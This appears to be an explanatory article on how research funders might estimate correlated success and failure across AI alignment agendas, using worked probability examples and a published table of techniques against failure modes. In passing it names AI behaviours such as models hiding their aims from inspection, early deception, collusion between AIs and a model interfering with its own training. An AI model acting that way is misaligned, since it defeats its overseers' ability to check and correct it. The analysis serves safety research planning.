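# Estimating which AI alignment agendas succeed or fail together

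## What it means for alignment agendas to rise or fall together

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend and to limit the harm from systems that do not. Researchers disagree about method, and they pursue several agendas at once. An agenda is a line of alignment research with a stated aim and method. It succeeds if it achieves that aim by a date the funder fixes in advance.

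Foundations and governments that fund alignment research often spread their money over several agendas because nobody knows which will work. This protects against failure only to the extent that the agendas can fail separately. If a single fact about AI systems would make all of them fail, funding four is not much safer than funding one. A funder therefore needs to estimate both how likely each agenda is to succeed and how far their successes and failures would coincide.

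### Four families of agendas

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review compiled by Apollo Research from its various authors' views, describes the aim as understanding the computational mechanisms underlying a neural network's capabilities in order to achieve concrete scientific and engineering goals. A developer with that understanding could check what a model is computing and rely less on guesses from its behaviour.

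Scalable oversight addresses the problem that people will have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot judge unaided. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, calls it amplified oversight and proposes using AI systems to help people supervise. One version is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. Debate assumes that true claims are easier to defend than false ones.

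Control aims for acceptable outcomes even if a model is misaligned, meaning that it acts against its developers' intentions. Shah and colleagues treat control as a second line of defence in case training fails to produce an aligned model.

Agent foundations is the agenda furthest from present-day systems. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey by Arb Research, describes the agenda's goal as philosophical clarity and mathematical formalisation of notions such as agency, optimisation and decision theory, which plans for aligning a superintelligence might need. In the essay *Agent foundations*, a practitioner describes the field as an attempt to understand agents, a real phenomenon, almost exclusively through mathematics, and admits that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects are right.

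### One pair of agendas, worked through

Let A and B be any two of the four agendas, and suppose a funder gives each a 0.3 probability of success. All the probabilities in this example are illustrative. The 0.3 is a marginal probability, which is the probability that one agenda succeeds regardless of whether the other does. The joint probability is the probability that both succeed, and it can't be calculated from the two marginals alone.

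If the funder regards A and B as independent, so that news about one would leave the estimate for the other where it was, the joint probability is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.51. (The subtraction is there because the cases in which both succeed would otherwise count twice.)

Suppose instead that the joint probability is 0.15. Out of a hundred equally likely outcomes, both agendas succeed in 15, A alone in 15, B alone in 15, and neither in 55. The chance of at least one success drops to 0.45, although each agenda still has a 0.30 chance of succeeding. If A and B always succeed or fail together, both succeed in 30 of the hundred outcomes and neither in 70, so adding B does not improve the funder's chance of at least one success.

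Covariance measures the departure from independence. For two success events it is the joint probability minus the product of the marginals, here 0.15 − 0.09 = 0.06. Covariances are awkward to compare across pairs, because 0.06 is a lot for two long shots and rather little for two even bets. Correlation removes the difficulty by rescaling covariance to lie between −1 and 1. For yes/no events statisticians write it φ:

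φ = covariance ÷ √[p(A) × (1 − p(A)) × p(B) × (1 − p(B))]

With both marginals at 0.3 the divisor is 0.21, and φ comes to 0.06 ÷ 0.21 = 0.29.

| Joint probability | Covariance | φ | At least one succeeds | B succeeds if A did | B succeeds if A failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | −0.09 | −0.43 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
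| 0.30 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The top row shows the best hedge these two agendas could offer. A joint probability cannot fall below zero, so the lowest possible φ for them is −0.43, not −1.

A positive φ hurts a funder who needs only one of two agendas to succeed and helps a funder who needs both. When control is a backup for an attempt to train an aligned model, either success is enough, and the correlation lowers the chance of success by six percentage points. When a plan needs both, as with an oversight method that is useless without interpretability tools, the same correlation raises the plan's chance of success from 0.09 to 0.15.

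Correlation between failures matters more as the number of agendas grows. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques, each with a 0.1 probability of failing. The probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 0.1 if the techniques always fail together.

The joint probability also determines how much the funder should revise one agenda's chances after seeing the other's outcome. Suppose that A's date comes first. A succeeds in 30 of the hundred cases, and B succeeds in 15 of those 30, so A's success raises B's probability from 0.30 to 0.50. A fails in the other 70 cases, and B succeeds in 15 of those, so A's failure lowers B's probability to 0.21. When the marginals are equal, the gap between the two revised probabilities equals φ. A's success moves B's probability more than A's failure does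 (up twenty points, compared with down nine) because an agenda with a 0.3 chance of success was more likely to fail, which makes its failure less surprising.

B's 0.21 chance of success when A fails matters for funding decisions. A funder who already backs A, and who needs only one success, gains from B only if A fails. B therefore adds 0.7 × 0.21, or about 0.15, to the chance of at least one success. An agenda independent of A, with a marginal probability of success of only 0.25, would add 0.175, so it would help this funder more than B even though it is less likely to succeed. Dung and Mai make the general point that research should often favour techniques whose failure modes are unlike those of the rest, even over techniques that are less likely to fail. By failure modes they mean conditions under which there is a non-negligible chance that a technique fails to provide safety.

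The covariances between four agendas fill a table of four rows and four columns, the covariance matrix, with each agenda's own variance on the diagonal (0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for A). A funder could judge the covariance of each of the six pairs separately, or use a kernel, a function that takes the descriptions of two agendas and returns the covariance of their prospects. A kernel that fits this example returns 0.06 for A and B, and 0.21 for A paired with itself. Adding a fifth agenda then requires only its description, instead of the four more judgements needed when judging each pair separately. The hard part is then deciding what the descriptions should contain and how the kernel should weigh that information.

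Even a complete matrix of pairwise correlations does not fully determine how agendas succeed or fail together. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that groups of research papers can depend on one another even when no two papers correlate. The same can be true of agendas. If three agendas each have a 0.3 chance of success and every pair has a φ of zero, the chance that at least one succeeds can be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.72, depending on how likely all three are to succeed at once.

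### Three things that go by the name "correlation"

The number worked out above describes one person's beliefs about two outcomes, and the matrix should contain only correlations of this kind. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017), a review of ways to obtain such beliefs from experts, defines two unknown quantities as independent for a person if learning about one would not change that person's beliefs about the other. Otherwise they are dependent, and the review calls dependence "a property of an expert's belief about the quantities".

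Experts can also make similar judgements. Five interpretability researchers from one laboratory may give nearly the same answers because they read the same papers and trust the same colleagues. Bowkis and colleagues list human reviewers' shared systematic biases as one source of correlated uncertainty in alignment research. Similarity between experts affects how much weight five matching answers deserve when someone combines expert answers or settles disagreements, but it does not show whether the agendas themselves succeed or fail together. For example, all five researchers might agree that A and B are independent, in which case they would all report a φ of zero.

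Agendas can also be linked by causal help, where one agenda's results make another more likely to work. Shah and colleagues expect interpretability to strengthen both the training of aligned models and the safeguards around misaligned ones. A funder can pay for this kind of help, which has a direction, whereas the covariance of A with B is the same as that of B with A. Suppose A and B are linked only because both depend on the same fact about AI systems. Learning that A had succeeded would raise B's probability of success from 0.30 to 0.50, but extra money for A would do nothing for B, because it would not change the fact. A funder who counted that rise as a return on investment in A would be mistaking evidence about B for an effect on B. A well-informed person's joint probability does reflect causal help, but it also reflects every other reason to expect A and B to succeed together, so φ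 alone cannot show how much of the link is due to help.

### A belief about a single world

Nobody can calculate from past outcomes how strongly the success of one alignment agenda is correlated with the success of another. An insurer can do this for flood and hail claims by counting the years in which both arrived. But by the target date each of the four agendas will have succeeded or failed only once, which gives one row of four yes-or-no answers, and computing a correlation takes many rows. Only one of the hundred cases in the example will happen, and together they express one person's uncertainty about which it will be.

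Werner and colleagues work with subjective probability, citing Leonard Savage's account, in which a person's preferences among lotteries give their probabilities. On that account, a funder who gives two agendas a joint probability of success of 0.15 would consider 15 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if both succeed. The funder may have good or poor reasons for that figure, and it may be inconsistent with other figures they have given, but there is no count of past cases to check it against. Werner and colleagues regard expert judgement as the only sensible source when relevant historical data are missing. They add that experts who know different things may assess dependence differently.

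The covariance someone should assign to two agendas depends on what they already know. For example, people may change how they build AI. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* describes a small research line motivated by the worry that current interpretability assumes a stable computational substrate. If later systems ran on something brain-like, today's tools for reading and steering a model's internal states would not transfer. *Agent foundations*, by contrast, treats the nature of agents as independent of substrate. Someone unsure whether such a change is coming therefore has a reason to link interpretability with other work on present-day networks, and much less reason to link it with agent foundations. Someone who already knew whether the change was coming would not have that reason to link them.

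A comment in the LessWrong discussion *Plans to build AGI with nuclear reactor-like safety lack*, responding to Dung and Mai's work, objects that it does not matter whether failure modes are correlated if an intelligent adversary can make otherwise unrelated failures happen together. This is a fair warning against inferring independence from how techniques fail in ordinary use. Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model learns to interfere with its own training and all the papers that had set this possibility aside fail together. But a covariance that expresses belief can take the adversary into account. A funder who thinks such an adversary is likely should give more probability to A and B failing together, which makes the covariance larger if the marginals stay at 0.3. The objection therefore affects how large the covariance should be, but the funder still seems to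 need an estimate of it.

### What researchers have published so far

Little has been written on this question. In 2025, Dung and Mai wrote that, to their knowledge, no one had yet specifically studied which AI safety techniques share failure modes, and they kept the statement unchanged in the published conference paper (Dung and Mai, 2026). They rate seven techniques against seven failure modes with ticks, crosses and question marks, but give no probabilities or covariances for the techniques. They deliberately exclude control, and agent foundations is not among the seven. Their analysis also concerns whether a technique would keep a system safe, which differs slightly from whether a research agenda delivers by a given date.

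As of October 2026, there appears to be no published numerical covariance matrix over alignment agendas. The forum post *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* describes the approaches of newer groups such as Redwood, ARC and Anthropic as "correlated with each other" because they all relate to a common stock of ideas and to the current machine-learning paradigm. This is a reason to expect a positive covariance, but the post does not estimate its size. Bowkis and colleagues analyse correlated uncertainty at more length, but they study how far to trust a body of research papers and give no figures for agendas.

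*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on the safety of AI agents, gives figures for a smaller case, a caregiver robot with three safety layers. It puts the probability that any given pair of layers fails together at 0.02. Two of the layers have failure probabilities of 0.05 and 0.10, so if they were independent, they would fail together with probability 0.005. The paper's figure is higher because the layers share a language model. The paper labels all these quantities illustrative, and the layers of one robot are very different from lines of research that may take years to succeed or fail.

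Some of the first studies that asked experts to estimate dependence between uncertain quantities date from the 1980s, according to Werner and colleagues. They found extensive guidance on eliciting one quantity at a time, but very little on eliciting several together.

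## Fixing the list of agendas and what counts as success

A correlation is between two events, so before asking anyone to estimate one, a funder has to list the agendas and define success for each. Both choices affect the correlations, even if the research itself doesn't change.

### How finely to divide the field

A list of n agendas has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair needs a correlation. That makes 6 correlations for the four families in the running example and 190 for a list of twenty agendas.

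Short lists of agendas hide differences within each family. Interpretability, for example, includes reverse engineering, which tries to recover the algorithms a network has learned. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes another approach, which applies lightweight tools to concrete safety problems without seeking a complete account of the model. Pragmatic work could succeed even if reverse engineering fails.

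A single correlation for a whole family of agendas can hide differences between its members. Suppose, for illustration, that pragmatic interpretability has a 0.2 chance of success and reverse engineering 0.125, independently, and that the funder counts the family as successful if either succeeds. The family's chance is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.3. Suppose also that control has a 0.3 chance overall, which rises to 0.5 if pragmatic interpretability succeeds, because control can use its monitoring tools. Reverse engineering doesn't affect control's chance. The correlation φ is then 0.22 between control and pragmatic interpretability, zero between control and reverse engineering, and 0.17 between control and the family as a whole. For a grant to either agenda, the family figure is wrong, since it is too low for pragmatic interpretability and too high for reverse engineering.

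A long list of agendas leaves few experts to judge each one. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) divided research on AI reliability and security into 105 sub-areas and asked experts to rate the importance and tractability of those they knew. Only 53 of the 515 researchers invited took part. They rated an average of about five sub-areas each, and 29 sub-areas drew too few ratings to analyse. Covering every pair would have been much harder, because 105 sub-areas form 5,460 pairs and someone who knows five sub-areas can judge only ten of them. Based on the reported mean and spread of the number of sub-areas each expert rated, the 53 experts could have covered at most about 900 pairs, and only if no two had judged the same pair.

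Fine divisions also produce overlapping entries. O'Brien and colleagues list "Oversight and monitoring of LLM-agents" separately from "Control mechanisms for untrusted models" but note an important overlap between them. Some of the correlation between such entries comes from counting the same work twice.

A reasonable rule is to split a family of agendas only when its parts would correlate differently with another agenda on the list, or when the funder might pay for one part and not the other. By that rule, interpretability should be at least two entries. The running example keeps it as one entry so that the matrix stays small enough to follow by hand.

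### A ready-made list and its limits

Arb Research offers the nearest thing to a ready-made list in its Shallow Review, which covers about 70 agendas and comes with its underlying data. Most entries have a theory of change, a short account of how the work would lead to safer AI. Many also have three classifications that a funder could use to compare agendas:

- General approach is the main kind of work: engineering (iterating on a model's outputs), behavioural (studying how outputs depend on inputs), cognitive (studying the algorithms inside) or mathematical and philosophical.
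- Target case is how difficult a version of the alignment problem the agenda tries to handle. In the optimistic case, a model's written reasoning is faithful and deception is hard for it. In the worst case, power-seeking is rife and models hide messages in their outputs. A pessimistic case lies between them. (The entries use the label "average" where the definitions would suggest "optimistic".)
- "Orthodox problems" are the difficulties that the agenda would affect if it succeeded. They come from a list by David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad.

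The interpretability agendas differ in the case they target, which confirms that they are a mixed family. In the review's data, reverse engineering targets the worst case, while sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activity into interpretable features, targets the average case.

The problem tags separate agendas less well. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists 29 agendas that address the risk that goals learned in training will not carry over correctly to new situations. It lists 26 under the risk of a superintelligence fooling its human supervisors and 24 under the difficulty of specifying human values, with some agendas listed under more than one problem. These three problems account for 79 of the 128 tags across all thirteen problems, so two agendas that share one of these three tags may have little else in common. No agenda addresses the possibility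 that a plan sufficient to solve alignment would be too complex for people to verify.

The tags also describe what an agenda would achieve if it worked, rather than what would make it fail. Debate and interpretability might both help with models that fool their supervisors, yet fail for unrelated reasons. Anyone who computes similarity from the tags has to allow for this.

Arb Research's team says it has specialist knowledge of almost none of the field and spent only about two hours on each entry. The problem tags and target cases are its best guesses. The team grouped work into agendas by similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators", so the entries are not all the same kind of thing. It also split and merged agendas as it worked, and it warns that the taxonomy is specific to its year. An attempt to have AI update the taxonomy from the papers gave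 poor results. A funder with a success date several years away should save a copy of the list at the start, because a later edition may have no entry for an agenda that experts have already assessed.

O'Brien and colleagues made a different list by revising a published overview of safety challenges for language models after consulting about 15 experts. Their list includes computer security (such as protecting model weights from theft), which Arb Research leaves out. It also includes iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), an oversight method in which a person uses copies of an AI assistant to do harder tasks than either could do alone. Developers then train a new model to imitate the combined result and repeat the process. The Shallow Review's section on making AI solve alignment has entries for debate and for weaker models supervising stronger ones, but none for IDA. O'Brien and colleagues'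 105 sub-areas fall into 20 categories, so a funder comparing categories would again have 190 pairs.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides much of the field by stage of development, with headings for specification and validation, for design and implementation, and for verification. These headings are useful for planning research, but each entry in the matrix has to be something that can succeed or fail, and a funder would struggle to say what it means for "design and implementation" to succeed.

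### An attempt to define success

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) summarises an effort to model the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic AI risk, using software that can take probabilities. One part of the model covers safety agendas, and IDA is its most detailed case. The project's members wanted the model to show when each agenda would lead to aligned high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do almost all the economically relevant information-processing work that people do.

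In the model, IDA is a workable solution only if it meets three requirements. First, the research must be sufficient before high-level machine intelligence arrives. The model estimates when it will be, allowing for investment, chance and a possible late burst of effort after a warning. Second, IDA must be competitive with other ways of building such machines, which means affordable training, competitive running costs and no ceiling on capability. Third, it must be outer aligned at optimum, meaning that any AI that is optimal by the training objective is at least trying to do what its overseer intends.

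Meeting all three would still not guarantee inner alignment, because training on a good objective can produce a model that doesn't pursue it. The project's members say they are unsure which parts of the alignment problem IDA is supposed to solve. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) evaluates every proposal on outer alignment, inner alignment, and competitiveness in training and in performance. A version of IDA with a good objective but a trained model that doesn't pursue it could therefore pass the project's test and fail Hubinger's.

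The project's members also say they did not know how to treat research that misses its final goal but produces useful insights, or an agenda that fails on its own terms but helps other agendas. For agent foundations, they considered one research programme, on highly reliable agent designs, and found that people disagreed even about the subject of the debate over its value. They settled for a simple placeholder based on whether the work is possible, how difficult it is and whether it can finish in time.

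Interpretability, which they call transparency, fitted their model worst, because the model gives each agenda a largely separate path to impact and interpretability tools are often components of other agendas. Hubinger's eleven proposals include debate and narrow reward modelling, each combined with transparency tools. If such a package counts as one agenda, its success is correlated with that of interpretability by definition. Suppose interpretability has a 0.3 chance of success, and debate would work half the time with the tools and never without them. The package then has a 0.15 chance of success and succeeds only when interpretability does, which gives φ = 0.64. If the funder instead defines success for debate as working when supplied with adequate tools, φ can be zero, even though the research and the funder's beliefs about it are the same.

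### Correlation that comes from the definition

Requiring agendas to finish before advanced AI arrives has a similar effect, and this requirement applies to almost every agenda. Suppose two agendas would each work with probability 0.4, independently. Suppose also that both definitions of success include "in time" and, for simplicity, that a single event with probability 0.5 decides whether there is enough time for both.

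Each agenda now succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Both succeed with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08, because the shared event has to happen only once. Independence would give 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the covariance is 0.04 and

φ = 0.04 ÷ (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.25.

More generally, if each agenda works with probability p and the shared condition holds with probability t, then φ = p(1 − t) ÷ (1 − pt). With p at 0.4, φ is 0.06 if the chance of enough time is 0.9, and 0.38 if that chance is 0.1. Experts who agree completely about the technical prospects of two agendas can therefore give quite different correlations because they expect advanced AI at different dates.

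This correlation is a real risk for a funder who needs results before advanced AI arrives, and adding a third technical approach would not remove it. But the funder needs to know where the correlation came from, because it is easy to count twice. If experts' correlation estimates already account for the deadline, adding a separate timing factor will exaggerate the link between the agendas.

Inconsistent definitions cause the opposite error. If "in time" is part of the definition of success for only one of the two agendas, the marginals are 0.2 and 0.4 and the joint probability is 0.08, the product of the marginals, as independence implies. The correlation disappears from the matrix although both agendas still face the same deadline.

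### Agendas meant for different worlds

Some agendas matter mainly if AI develops in a particular way. Steven Byrnes studies how to make brain-like AI safe. In a comment to the MTAIR project, he wrote that his agenda is primarily useful if human intelligence comes mostly from legible learning algorithms in the brain, and if people reverse-engineer or reinvent those algorithms before anyone builds high-level machine intelligence another way. He compared it with research that assumes advanced AI will resemble today's most impressive systems, and thought both were worth doing as contingency planning. In *My AGI safety research*, a review of his work in 2025, he still expects the decisive algorithm to be different from large language models and more powerful.

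*My research agenda and work* instead plans for language models extended with continuous learning and executive function, and names Byrnes's scenario as one that could overtake this route. The two agendas therefore prepare for different systems to arrive first.

Whether the two agendas' successes are positively or negatively correlated depends on what the funder means by success. Suppose, for illustration, that extended language models have a 0.6 chance of being the first route to advanced AI and brain-like systems have a 0.3 chance. Suppose also that each agenda has a 0.5 chance of producing an adequate plan for its own scenario, regardless of which scenario arises.

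If success means that an agenda's plan is adequate and its scenario arises, the two agendas succeed with probabilities 0.3 and 0.15. Only one route can come first, so the probability that both succeed is zero. The covariance is therefore −0.045, and the correlation φ is −0.28. A shared technical difficulty could not make the correlation positive, because the joint probability would still be zero.

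If success means that a plan would be adequate if its scenario arose, each agenda has a 0.5 chance of success and both can succeed. A common difficulty then matters, because both plans might depend on whether developers can reliably set the motivations of any powerful learning system. If that dependence raises the probability that both succeed from 0.25 to 0.30, φ is 0.20.

The negative figure suits a funder who wants at least one agenda to help in whichever scenario occurs, and it shows that the two agendas are a good hedge. The positive figure is better for deciding what a technical failure in one agenda implies about the other. It is also more practical to ask experts for, because the funder can keep the probabilities of the scenarios separate and update them as AI develops without asking about the plans again. However, at most one of the two routes will come first, so nobody will see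 both plans used as intended, and a judge has to assess each plan against a written description of its scenario.

### A template for one success definition

*Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, a paper from the MTAIR project, argues that respondents must understand a question and interpret it the same way before anyone asks them for numbers. The project had started with a simpler exercise, tested only within the project, in which participants sort cards labeled with AI safety terms into groups and explain their choices. A funder could use the same exercise to check whether experts interpret a definition of success the same way.

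A usable definition has four parts. The example below is for pragmatic interpretability, and its details are illustrative.

| Part | What the funder writes down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deliverable | A result that outsiders can check, with a threshold | A published method that identifies the hidden goal in at least 16 of 20 test models prepared by an outside team |
| Date | A calendar date | 31 December 2030 |
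| Judge | Who decides, and how they treat unclear evidence | Three named researchers with no stake in the agenda; an unclear result counts as failure |
| Background conditions | What the judge takes as given, and which risks the funder tracks separately | The test models are neural networks of the kind in use in 2026. The result counts even if advanced AI arrives first or works differently |

With a calendar date as the deadline, the definition of success doesn't depend on when advanced AI arrives. The funder can then add the risk that it arrives too early once, for all agendas together. Partial success can be a second event with a lower threshold, perhaps 8 models out of 20. If one panel judges every agenda and nobody knows how strict it will be, all the results depend on its strictness, which correlates them just as a deadline tied to advanced AI would. Numerical thresholds reduce this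 problem by leaving less to the panel's judgment.

The deliverable is hardest to define for theoretical work, where a negative result may be valuable. One outcome Byrnes is aiming for is a demonstration that no safe brain-like design is possible, since it would give people a reason to discourage that line of development. Arb Research's theory of change for agent foundations also includes finding impossibility results. Suppose researchers in agent foundations proved that no oversight method can work on sufficiently capable models. If such a proof counts as success for agent foundations, that agenda would succeed by showing that oversight fails, which lowers the correlation between the two. If only results that developers can build on count, the proof would not lower the correlation in this way.

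## Deriving correlations from shared assumptions and shared failure modes

Two agendas can fail together because both depend on the same condition. If a funder writes down which conditions each agenda depends on and how likely each condition is to hold, they can calculate the correlations instead of guessing them pair by pair.

### The common-cause model

An assumption is a condition in the world that an agenda needs in order to succeed. A common-cause model links agendas only through assumptions that several of them need. Building one takes four steps:

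1. List the assumptions of every agenda.
2. Give each assumption a probability of holding.
3. Mark which agendas need it.
4. Estimate each agenda's chance of success if everything it needs holds.

Werner and colleagues describe the general technique as adding variables whose uncertainty is easier to judge, ideally ones an expert can treat as independent of each other. In their example, a manager oversees a project made up of activities with uncertain costs. The manager can judge directly how the costs move together, or can model the outside factors that affect several activities at once and calculate the dependence from those.

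Call two agendas X and Y, and let r(X) be X's chance of success if all its assumptions hold. If the assumptions are independent of each other, X's marginal probability of success, p(X), is r(X) multiplied by the probability of each assumption X needs. The same goes for Y.

Both agendas succeed only if every assumption that either of them needs holds and each then delivers. The joint probability is therefore r(X) × r(Y) multiplied by the probabilities of all those assumptions, with each assumption counted once. The product of the two marginals contains almost the same terms, but it counts every shared assumption twice. Dividing by the extra terms gives

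p(X and Y) = p(X) × p(Y) ÷ s,

where s is the probability that all the shared assumptions hold. If the agendas share no assumptions, s is 1 and they are independent. The covariance is p(X) × p(Y) × (1/s − 1), and

φ = (1/s − 1) × √[odds(X) × odds(Y)],

where an agenda's odds are p ÷ (1 − p). The earlier formula for two agendas with a common deadline is the special case of one shared assumption and two equally promising agendas.

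In the formula, the number of shared assumptions matters less than how doubtful they are. Five shared assumptions, each with a probability of 0.95, give an s of 0.77 and a 1/s − 1 of 0.29. One shared assumption with a probability of 0.5 gives a 1/s − 1 of 1, so with the same marginals it produces more than three times as much covariance as the other five combined.

The derivation requires the assumptions to be independent of each other. It also requires that, once we know which assumptions hold, the success of one agenda gives no further information about the success of the other.

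### The four agendas worked through

The table applies the procedure to the running example. All its numbers are illustrative, and the resulting marginals replace the 0.3 from the earlier two-agenda example.

| Assumption | Probability | Interpretability | Oversight | Control | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1. Advanced AI resembles today's neural networks | 0.8 | needs | needs | needs | |
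| A2. Models do not hide their aims from inspection and training | 0.6 | needs | needs | | |
| A3. There is enough time | 0.5 | needs | | | needs |
| A4. People and weaker systems can judge stronger ones | 0.6 | | needs | needs | |
| Chance if all needed assumptions hold | | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Marginal probability | | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.05 |

Control does not need A2, because it is designed for misaligned models, but it needs A4, because someone or something has to recognise harmful actions. The only assumption agent foundations needs is enough time, because its mathematics is meant to apply to any agent. Even with enough time, its chance of success is low. The example treats oversight and control as quick enough that timing does not matter. It includes time only as an assumption, not in the definitions of success.

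Oversight and control, for example, share A1 and A4, which both hold with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The product of the two agendas' unrounded marginals is 0.2016 × 0.384 = 0.077. Dividing by 0.48 gives a joint probability of 0.161, so the covariance is 0.084 and φ is 0.43.

| Pair | Shared assumptions | s | Joint probability | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | A1, A4 | 0.48 | 0.161 | 0.43 |
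| Interpretability and oversight | A1, A2 | 0.48 | 0.081 | 0.27 |
| Interpretability and agent foundations | A3 | 0.50 | 0.019 | 0.11 |
| Interpretability and control | A1 | 0.80 | 0.092 | 0.10 |
| Oversight and agent foundations | none | 1 | 0.010 | 0 |
| Control and agent foundations | none | 1 | 0.019 | 0 |

The oversight–interpretability pair has the same s as the oversight–control pair, but a lower φ, because interpretability is less likely to succeed than control. Interpretability and agent foundations share the most doubtful assumption on the list, but their φ is only 0.11 because agent foundations will probably fail even if there is enough time.

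The covariance matrix, with each agenda's variance on the diagonal, is:

| | Interpretability | Oversight | Control | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.155 | 0.042 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| Oversight | 0.042 | 0.161 | 0.084 | 0 |
| Control | 0.018 | 0.084 | 0.237 | 0 |
| Agent foundations | 0.010 | 0 | 0 | 0.048 |

If oversight succeeded, the funder would know that A1 and A4 both hold, and control's chance of success would rise from 0.38 to 0.80. If oversight failed, control's chance would fall to 0.28, because the cause might be that A1 or A4 doesn't hold.

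The probability that at least one of the four agendas succeeds is 0.53. If the agendas were independent, with the same individual probabilities of success, it would be 0.62, so a funder who ignored their shared assumptions would overestimate the chance of at least one success by nine percentage points. The probability that all four succeed is 0.006, about nine times what it would be if they were independent. A common-cause model gives a probability for every combination of successes and failures, which pairwise correlations alone cannot do.

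If the funder became certain that advanced AI will resemble today's networks, interpretability and control would no longer share any uncertain assumption, and their φ would drop from 0.10 to zero. The φ between oversight and control would drop only to 0.37, because both would still depend on A4.

### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

The closest published work to such a table is by Dung and Mai. They start from failure modes, which are roughly the negations of assumptions. For example, their list includes the condition under which A4 fails, that judging an answer is no easier than producing it. They separate general failure modes, which can affect techniques that work in very different ways, from specific ones. For example, if falsehoods are as easy to defend as truths, debate is likely to fail but most other techniques are unaffected. They analyze only general failure modes because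 those are likely to make several techniques fail at once.

Three of the seven techniques are already, or easily could be, part of standard language model training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs and training steers the model towards the outputs they prefer. RLAIF replaces some or all of those ratings with ratings that an AI system gives based on written principles. Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a capable model on the judgements of a weaker supervisor, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.

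Debate and iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) are the oversight methods described earlier. Representation engineering finds and adjusts the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions without pursuing goals of its own.

In the table below, "yes" means that Dung and Mai consider the technique prone to the failure mode.

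| Technique | Developers won't pay the cost of safety | Extreme or sudden capability gains | Early deception | Collusion between AIs | Emergent misalignment | Judging no easier than doing | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
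| Debate | ? | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | ? | no | ? | no | no | no |
| IDA | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

Emergent misalignment is the finding that training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in many unrelated areas. Dangerous generalisation is when a model behaves well in training but badly in situations that training did not cover.

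Dung and Mai filled in the cells one technique at a time, arguing for each answer and citing experiments where they could. RLHF gets a "no" for cost because companies already use it for commercial reasons, and a "no" for collusion because people supply the feedback. It gets a "yes" for emergent misalignment because the models that showed the effect had gone through RLHF.

The evidence behind other cells is weaker. Nobody outside the developer knows whether the models in the original emergent misalignment study had also gone through RLAIF, but Dung and Mai give RLAIF a "yes" because it trains a model in much the same way as RLHF. They call their analysis highly exploratory and expect it to change with later evidence.

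Dung and Mai draw three conclusions from the table. The techniques that are cheap to adopt (RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation) share almost all their failure modes, so relying on them together is risky. Scientist AI and IDA have few failure modes but cost more, which may make them better suited to public funding than to companies in a race. Debate and representation engineering complement each other because together they avoid almost every failure mode except dangerous generalisation, although nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose system. They also identify generalisation as a research priority because it threatens every technique except Scientist AI.

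However, their text and table disagree in several places. The text says that the AIs working on different parts of a task under IDA may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks IDA as prone to neither. The discussion also omits IDA from the techniques that might escape early deception. For Scientist AI, the text lists capability gains as a failure mode, but the table has a question mark. The discussion says that representation engineering is prone only to deception, but the table and the detailed analysis also include dangerous generalisation.

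These differences change how much two techniques appear to overlap. One simple measure of overlap divides the number of failure modes that both techniques share by the number that affect at least one of them. The overlap between IDA and RLAIF is 1/7 according to the table, where they share only dangerous generalisation, but 3/7 according to the text, where they also share deception and collusion.

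Deriving a correlation from shared failure modes requires further assumptions. Suppose, for illustration, that each failure mode has a 0.2 chance of arising, independently of the others, and always defeats the techniques prone to it, and that nothing else can defeat a technique. If we follow the table, the correlation (φ) between RLAIF and IDA is then 0.20, and IDA has a 0.64 chance of working. If we follow the text, the correlation is 0.47 and IDA's chance is 0.41. Changing two of the table's 49 cells is therefore enough to make IDA look like a rather poor complement to RLAIF instead of a fairly good one.

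The 0.2 cannot come from the table, and Dung and Mai do not go as far as assuming that a failure mode always defeats a technique prone to it. Deriving correlations from their analysis requires adding estimates of how likely each failure mode is and how much damage it does.

### A model of vaccine candidates

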